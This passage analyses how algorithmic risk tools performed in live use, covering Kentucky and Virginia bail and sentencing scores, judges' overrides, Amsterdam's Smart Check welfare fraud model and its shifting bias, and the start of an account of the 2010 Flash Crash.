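### Kentucky's judges drift back

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In the version that began in March 2011, each "yes" on a list of questions added points. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A law that took effect that June required judges to consider the score in every bail decision. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but a judge could override it by giving a reason.

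Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million cases. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports. The total number of people released rose much less, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased.

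That increase is consistent with the simulation, where jailing some high-risk people whom judges had released prevented extra crime. Kentucky's default encouraged judges to release people at low and moderate risk but included no instruction to hold anyone else, so missed hearings were likely to rise somewhat even if the scores were accurate.

By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial change in bail practice had also disappeared, because judges "were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson told The Intercept. An official who evaluated the law after six months would have seen the 13-point rise and had no reason to expect the decline. Kentucky replaced the scoring tool in July 2013, so the later figures do not show how judges felt about a single tool.

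Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Defendants with 13 points received a recommendation for lenient bail and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Albright compared how judges treated these marginal cases before and after the recommendations began, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. This is probably because the recommendation protected judges from blame. If the defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state's own tool had supported release.

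A forecast based only on a test of predictive accuracy will miss this effect. If Albright's explanation is right, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In an earlier study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges in counties with larger white populations responded more to the new default. Both patterns would widen the racial gap in bail decisions even if the scores themselves were fair. Stevenson, who looked at detention rather than the type of bail, found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for regional differences in trends. This is compatible with Albright's findings because a defendant given harsher bail terms may still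 get out by paying.

### Virginia's scores and the people they did not flag

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found in a policy brief that risk scores had little effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia. In their longer study of Virginia, they explain how judges can respond to a score without changing total incarceration.

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, legislators set a goal of diverting 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score from 1,500 past cases and set a cutoff to identify the lowest-risk quarter. From July 2002, the front page of the judge's worksheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" if an eligible offender scored below the cutoff. The alternative could be probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter term in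 jail.

A cutoff that flags a quarter of offenders for diversion will divert a quarter only if judges follow every recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges followed 44 per cent of recommendations. At that rate, if the cutoff flagged 25 of every 100 offenders, judges would divert 11 of them, including some they would have diverted without a score.

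They measured the scores' influence in two ways. First, they compared offenders just below a cutoff with offenders just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups are nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences shows that the recommendation mattered. This does not reveal whether total incarceration rose or fell, so the researchers also used a difference-in-differences design:

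effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before).

Sentences for offenders who were not eligible for a risk score show how sentencing would probably have changed without the scores. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those rated as higher risk.

| Offenders | Purpose of the score | Difference at the cutoff | Net effect of introducing it |
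|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, larceny and fraud | Divert people at low risk | Those just above it were 6 points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer | No detectable change in either |
| Sex offences | Permit longer sentences for people at higher risk | Those just above it were 6 points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 34% longer | For rape, 5 points less incarceration and sentences about 24% shorter |

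The recommendations clearly influenced judges in both groups, but neither net effect was what the commission wanted. Judges seem to have responded both when the box recommending diversion was ticked and when it was left empty, which now made a nonviolent offender look like a bad risk. Sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

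The result for rape is stranger, because judges were allowed to use the score only to lengthen sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges politically, as several judges had suggested to them in interviews. A judge who gives a convicted rapist a short sentence takes a personal risk, which is smaller when the commission has not issued a warning. This resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky, but neither study measured judges' motives directly.

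Incarceration did not change, and the final estimates in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) provide little evidence that the score reduced crime by sending more dangerous offenders to prison in place of less dangerous ones. After the score was introduced, the share of eligible offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to other offenders, from a base of about 19 per cent. The 95 per cent range runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, so the data are consistent with no effect but not with a large fall in reoffending.

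One reason is that judges also wanted to show mercy to young offenders. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, more than the nine points for having been in jail or prison at least five times. Young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. In the 2023 appendix, offenders under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older people with the same score and recommended sentence, even when the same judge sentenced both. A simulation that measures success by future crime would count much of this mercy as error.

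In the same comparison, Black offenders received sentences about 12 per cent longer than otherwise similar offenders. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the score widened racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the recommendations.

The tool was also weak, regardless of how judges used it. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 0.579, meaning that a randomly chosen offender who was convicted again had a 57.9% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more details about each case, and it reached only 0.591. Virginia's score covered a fairly uniform group of nonviolent offenders, who are hard to tell apart, so the state probably could never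 have achieved gains as large as those in New York's simulation.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, seems more favourable. It reports markedly less jail time for people the score rated low risk, although racial bias persisted. This agrees with the difference Stevenson and Doleac found at the cutoff. Measuring whether the state jailed fewer people also requires counting those who did not get the recommendation.

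### When judges overrule the score

Lipsky's account of front-line discretion implies that results should vary between judges who use the same tool. They did in Virginia, where Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in how they used the scores. This variation alone does not show whether the overrides were mistakes, because a judge may know something that the score omits.

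Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this on bail decisions in a large American city. They compared each judge's decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Holding the rate fixed matters because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if she chooses them badly. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They appeared to use relevant information that it lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

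Allowing overrides would therefore be wrong for some judges, and so would forbidding them. An official could learn which judges override well only from a long record of their decisions, not from the tool's average accuracy.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used checklist that scores defendants' risks of missing court and committing new crimes. From 2017 to 2019 the court gave the judge the scores and a bail recommendation in a random half of cases and withheld them in the rest. Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang, James Greiner and colleagues analysed the first year's 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men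 with high scores.

Randomisation also helps with the problem of unobserved outcomes. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. In the half without scores, the judge releases 150 people who then offend, and in the half with scores, the judge releases 130. Chance aside, both halves contain the same number of people who would offend if released, so the judge must have held 20 more of them in the half with scores. Similarly, if 700 people go free and stay out of trouble without scores but only 670 do with them, the scores led the judge to hold 30 more people unnecessarily. Researchers can calculate both differences without identifying the individuals.

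Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Melody Huang and colleagues used this reasoning in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) and found that the recommendations did not make judges more accurate in deciding whether to impose cash bail. Replacing the judges with the tool, or with a large language model of the time, would have made decisions worse.

This seems to conflict with the New York simulation and the finding about the 90 per cent, but the tools and places differ. The Public Safety Assessment is a short checklist designed for use across the country, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on New York City's own records. Judges in a small county court may also have more time to learn about each defendant. The Dane County trial is the most direct evidence of what happens when judges receive risk scores, but it covers one county and its published analyses rely on early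 data.

### Why a test of the model is not a forecast

Divide defendants into groups by risk score. Let w be a group's share of all defendants, and let j be the share of that group whom judges jail. Introducing the score changes the overall jailing rate by

ΔJ = Σ w × (j with the score − j without it), summed over all groups.

A test on past records can supply w, the jailing rates without the score, and an estimate of how often each group reoffends. The jailing rates with the score depend on decisions that judges have not yet made. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated these rates by assuming that everyone above a certain rank goes to jail and everyone below it is released.

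In Virginia, the result could depend heavily on that missing term. Suppose the score flags a quarter of offenders for diversion, and judges jail 6 percentage points fewer of them. If judges also jail 2 percentage points more of everyone else, then ΔJ = 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0. The tool has changed decisions in both groups, but the overall share of offenders jailed is the same. A more accurate score would not have warned officials of this, because the 2-point increase comes from how judges interpret an empty box.

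Virginia piloted an earlier version of the nonviolent score in six judicial circuits in the late 1990s. Stevenson and Doleac later evaluated those circuits and found broadly the same results as in the rest of the state. The earlier tool differed in its details, so the match is imperfect evidence. But the commission could probably have learned before 2002 that total incarceration would not fall, if someone had compared the pilot circuits with others and counted the offenders whom the tool did not flag.

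Kentucky's decline would have been harder to detect in advance. A one-year pilot might have recorded the judges' initial response and missed their return to old habits. The Dane County analyses have the same limit, since a judge's use of scores in the first year may not last.

### Would firmer rules have delivered the gains?

Supporters of risk scores can reply that these courts never properly tried them. Judges ignored more than half of Virginia's diversion recommendations, and Kentucky's judges could depart from the default by giving a reason. On this view, the simulations were sound, and the states failed to train judges or hold them to the results. The finding that most judges' overrides make decisions worse is good evidence for this view.

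Virginia's rules did especially little to make judges follow the risk score. The state requires judges to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and from 2009 legislators formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But the risk score only widened the range of sentences that counted as compliant, so a judge could still give a low-risk offender the usual jail term without having to explain it. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that scores can achieve reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations.

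In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict adherence to the guidelines and concluded that it would have reduced incarceration. The result depends on what counts as adherence, because the guidelines did not specify what sentence a diverted offender should receive or how judges should treat everyone else. Four simulations in the 2023 appendix use different assumptions. In one, every low-risk offender avoids jail, and the share incarcerated falls by 19 percentage points. In another, low-risk offenders who would have gone to prison serve a year in jail, high-risk offenders get the sentences judges typically gave them, and the share incarcerated rises by 5 points. Typical sentences became shorter in all four, by 12 to 51 per cent.

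Strict adherence to the score would also have treated young offenders more harshly than judges did. In the 2019 simulations, it raised the incarceration rate of offenders under 23 by 15 percentage points, and their sentences by 53 per cent, relative to older offenders. When judges were free to depart from the score, the relative increases were 4 points and 12 per cent. Legislators might accept the larger increases as a trade-off, or remove age from the score, which would make it less accurate. Better prediction cannot settle this choice, because it is about whom to punish.

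Training might correct plain errors, such as reading an empty box as a warning, and the habits of the best judges may be teachable. None of these studies tested either idea. Training can't create places in treatment programmes, and research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests that judges divert more low-risk offenders in counties where such alternatives exist.

A binding rule would shift some discretion to the people who complete the worksheets. In Virginia, probation officers and prosecutors do this, and about 30 per cent of offenders who appeared eligible had no score. Imperfect data explain some of the missing scores, but the commission's staff said that scores were more likely to be missing when a prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that anyone had manipulated the points. However, a prosecutor who disliked a recommendation could hope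 that the judge would ignore it under the voluntary system, but not under a binding rule.

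## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: careful tests that did not predict live use

American courts adopted risk scores with little evidence of how judges would use them. Amsterdam's welfare department prepared more thoroughly for its risk model, Smart Check, which picked out benefit applications for investigation. Staff tested the model on real applications, compared it with the city's caseworkers, found a bias against migrants and corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women more often than men.

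Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model, but privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' data, so it ran their tests on its own records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

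### The childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of claimants. It wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry put the number at about 26,000 families, according to *AI Debris* (2026). MIT Technology Review reported nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families lost their homes and some couples divorced (European AI & Society Fund, *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

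Other Dutch systems had failed too. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the judges thought the law gave too little weight to privacy. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

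In 2019 the city began designing a model to replace screening by caseworkers, who read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), they also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back.

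Before the pilot, the city forecast that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city also forecast more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics, better selection than staff could manage, and fewer unnecessary investigations.

### How Smart Check scored an application

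Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much each input raised or lowered a score. The model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity.

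The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An enforcement officer then checked whether the flag was justified. If it was, a second officer investigated and a third employee decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label depended partly on the judgement of whoever applied it.

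Amsterdam's training data had the same kind of gap as American bail records. It covered people someone had already chosen to investigate, so the model had little evidence about errors in applications that caseworkers had let through.

### Bias in the first version

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

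Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
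| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag 346, including 137 wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, including 177 wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth because a flag against a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake.

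Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This is a reasonable aim for a city worried about harassing innocent people, but the measure depends on how many people in each group deserve investigation as well as on how the model behaves.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

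### Correcting the bias by reweighting

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 investigations of people with a Western nationality and 100 of people with a non-Western one, and that investigators found a problem in 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. A model that is not given nationality may still learn this difference from other inputs that correlate with nationality.

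A common formula gives each case this weight:

weight = cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated / actual cases.

Half of all 200 investigations found a problem, so if nationality made no difference there would be 50 cases in each row of the table:

| Nationality and outcome | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
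| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts one and a half times as much as a mistake on one with a weight of 0.83. With these weights, scoring non-Western applicants as riskier does less to reduce the model's training error. Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

The city corrected the model only for nationality. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also widened substantially.

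When groups differ in how often they merit investigation, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure at once, but it can equalise several. This known result is narrower than Lighthouse Reports' claim that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed in that situation. A model that flagged 40 per cent of each group, and was wrong about 35 per cent of those it flagged in each, would match three of the four measures in the table. It would miss a larger share of the faulty applications in one group, which the city might or might not find acceptable.

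### Who approved the model and who objected

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

After a presentation and further meetings, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. Members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure somewhat understates the share of applications the model was meant to flag, which included those with honest mistakes. The developers removed age and some other inputs but continued.

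Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. The result for parents was an example of this general kind of problem. De Zwart also doubted that any adjustment could justify judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour.

Elected councillors had little say before the pilot. They heard about it in March 2023, the month officials had set for its launch, after the city had worked on the model for years.

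### The 2023 pilot

The pilot ran for several months in spring and summer 2023, though published accounts disagree on the exact dates. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, but each was barely more likely to uncover a problem.

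The city's own account is more favorable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports states that Smart Check had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left no current caseworker results to compare it with. The journalists have published the counts behind their analysis, so their version is easier to check.

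"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, a rate 22 per cent higher for women. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be about 3.1 percentage points, larger than the difference of 2.2 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of men and 24.4 per cent of women, the difference would be 4.4 points and the margin 4.1, barely enough to rule out chance. Bias involving smaller groups would be even harder to assess.

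Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. In the 10 per cent example, the same gap across about 3,100 applications would have been hard to attribute to chance, and another year at the pilot's pace would have covered more applications than that. The extra testing would also have exposed more people to wrongful investigation.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project. Officials estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total was less than a quarter of the savings they had forecast for a single year.

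No pilot could have provided certainty about bias. In October 2023, Amsterdam's audit office advised the city's executive to discuss with councillors how much certainty they should aim for. The executive promised to hold that discussion in the first half of 2024, but Groot Wassink had already stopped the pilot by then.

### Why the results changed

The excess of flags is the easiest part to explain. The false positive rates in the first table imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in that data merited investigation. If only 7 per cent did in live use, and the original model kept the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 3 per cent of Dutch applicants and wrongly flag 24 per cent. Nearly nine in ten flags would then be mistakes, compared with four in ten in the test. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and that the city could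 easily have raised it.

A lower share of faulty applications does not explain why the bias reversed. The city's chosen measure has two parts:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of applicants who do not merit investigation.

Suppose that, after reweighting, the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all applicants in each group in that data. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would still have wrongly flagged about 26 per cent of the Dutch and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If those rates held in live use and 7 per cent of each group merited investigation, the model would wrongly flag about 25 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 32 per cent of all non-Dutch ones, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

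Something else must have changed, or chance played a part. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) explains that a gap in false positive rates carries over to new data if people from the same group, with the same true status, have the same mix of inputs in both datasets. Amsterdam's training data probably did not meet this condition. A woman whom a caseworker found suspicious but investigators cleared may have quite different inputs from the average woman with nothing wrong in her application.

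However, the applications from 2021 and 2022 were much closer to live ones, and the reweighted model seems to have looked fair on those. One possible reason is that the developers had already used them to discover the bias. They adjusted the model until the gap in those applications closed. If the original model would have shown a smaller gap among applicants in 2023, the same correction would have been too large and created a bias in the opposite direction.

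City staff decided which flags were wrong, so their judgements may also have affected the results. The pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern the city had found among its own caseworkers. A change in how staff judged borderline cases could alter the measured bias even if the model treated everyone as before. Lighthouse Reports found it difficult to identify the cause of the worse results, and nobody has published evidence that settles the question. The reversal probably did not come from applicants adapting to the model, the explanation that the theory of performative prediction would suggest, because they had only a few months to learn how it worked.

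Researchers already knew about this problem. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) found that most work on fair algorithms is evaluated on the assumption that training and test data come from the same population. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) used American demographic and income data to show that changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a hypothetical model less fair and less accurate. It added that developers may be unable to model such changes in advance. Amsterdam could therefore have known that its fairness result might not last, but probably not which groups would be disadvantaged.

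### Did the pilot succeed or should it never have started?

On one reading, the pilot served its purpose. The city stated what it expected, measured the results and stopped when they fell short. It spent a modest sum, and staff reviewed every flag before anyone lost a benefit. Australian officials, by comparison, went ahead with Robodebt despite the results of its pilot.

Critics reply that the city should never have got that far. The Participation Council and de Zwart had objected to profiling applicants at all, so a lower error rate would not have resolved their objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions about which kinds of profiling are justified. She also recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more personal contact between staff and residents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people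 who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Against the model's critics, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that stopping Smart Check sent applications back to caseworkers whose screening the city had found to be biased. The Netherlands Court of Audit had similarly warned in *audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks, since staff have more to do by hand and receive fewer warnings of misuse. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, accepted that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Her answer is consistent, but it implies that abandoning the model did not by itself make applicants' treatment fair.

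The critics have the stronger argument about the order of events. Councillors could have debated in 2021, without any results from the model, whether a city may profile every applicant to find a small number of errors. The defenders are right that a trial on new applications was needed to reveal the reversal, but the city could have run that trial of the corrected version without consequences for applicants, as it had when it tested the first version.

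### What Amsterdam and the Dutch state did next

Amsterdam has not returned to using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. In March 2025 Bodaar said, "We're not going to do that anymore." The city did not give up algorithms in general. In its October 2023 reply to the audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, the executive had rejected a ban and promised clearer rules for bias tests. It also agreed that high-risk algorithms should need its approval.

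The city softened some of its enforcement instead. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) narrowed the definition of a breach of the duty to inform to deliberate attempts to misuse benefits, which excludes honest mistakes.

Amsterdam also abolished the Participation Council. The executive proposed this on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot, though no published document connects the two decisions. Gemeente Amsterdam's 2025 rules for its successor, the Advisory Council, bar former members of the Participation Council from joining. An amendment that October, the *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, reserved at least six of the new council's maximum of twelve seats for clients or representatives of client organisations.

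The main change at national level came from the EU's Court of Justice. European privacy law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and in December 2023 the court ruled that a German credit agency, Schufa, was making such a decision when it issued a score that banks almost always followed. The Dutch state's lawyers then advised that risk selection by the tax authority probably fell under the same restriction. Since no Dutch law specifically authorised it, every public body that profiled people in this way might have been acting unlawfully. In March 2024 parliament asked the government for an inventory of its profiling tools.

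The Dutch data protection authority offered a way out that October. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, sets out its five conditions for profiling without a specific law:

- The agency has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- A person makes a meaningful assessment before the profile has consequences.
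- The profiling does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The people affected can find out about it.

The cabinet adopted the advice. Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, argues that the advice overlooks further requirements in European human rights law. The second condition would have mattered most for Smart Check, because in the spring of 2023 the city had good reason to think it had met the first.

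Amsterdam still lacked good evidence about bias among its caseworkers. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, officials conceded that they could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. They planned a trial that would add random checks to the checks prompted by suspicion. Random checks can uncover errors among people nobody suspected, which the records used to train Smart Check could not reveal. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

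*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, found that researchers had done few independent evaluations of comparable systems in live use.

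## The US stock market in 2010 and 2015: interacting algorithms and safeguards

Amsterdam's officials owned the model whose behaviour they were trying to predict, but the thousands of trading programs in the US stock market belong to competing firms, and each program reacts to what the others do. Two federal agencies oversee this trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news about the companies could explain either movement, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016).

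### How one large sale emptied the market

The crash began in the market for index futures. An index future is a contract whose value on a set date depends on the level of a share index, so an investor can use it to bet on the whole market, or insure against a fall, without trading shares in hundreds of companies. The most heavily traded one, the E-mini, is worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or about $55,000 at the time. Traders post orders to buy or sell at stated prices, and the orders waiting to be filled form the order book. A market is liquid if the book holds enough orders near the current price to absorb a big sale without the price changing much.

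*The Flash Crash*, another paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the two agencies' joint report of September 2010. The report starts with a single order to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling them at 2:32 p.m. New York time to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

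The rule depends on a busy market being a liquid one, which is usually the case. But that afternoon, investors were nervous about European government debt and buyers were scarce. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every resale counted as volume, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose.

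The program's own sales could make it sell faster. Suppose each contract it sells leads to k contracts of trading within a minute, counting resales. The program responds by selling 0.09 × k more. If k is below about 11, each round of added sales is smaller than the last, but above that each round is larger. Nobody could have found k by reading the program's instructions, because it depended on how other firms' programs would react.

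By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained in the E-mini's book, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a rule about stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next, so the exchange pauses trading if a chain of them would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. An auction then set a new price, the fall ended, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

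Individual shares fared worse, because many firms had switched off their programs while they checked whether the prices were real. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. The SEC's chair reported that month that Procter & Gamble had fallen by about 37 per cent, and that more than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) had temporarily lost over half their value. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

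The one-cent prices came from stub quotes. Exchange rules required market makers, firms that stand ready to trade, to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at a penny. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* explains that nobody meant such trades to happen. The rule therefore depended on an implicit prediction that better offers would always be available.

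The US also had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule dating from the 1980s that stops all share trading after a very large fall. It was not triggered on 6 May because the Dow never fell by the required 10 per cent. After 2:30 p.m., a fall of that size would not have stopped trading anyway.

### Why the cause is still in dispute

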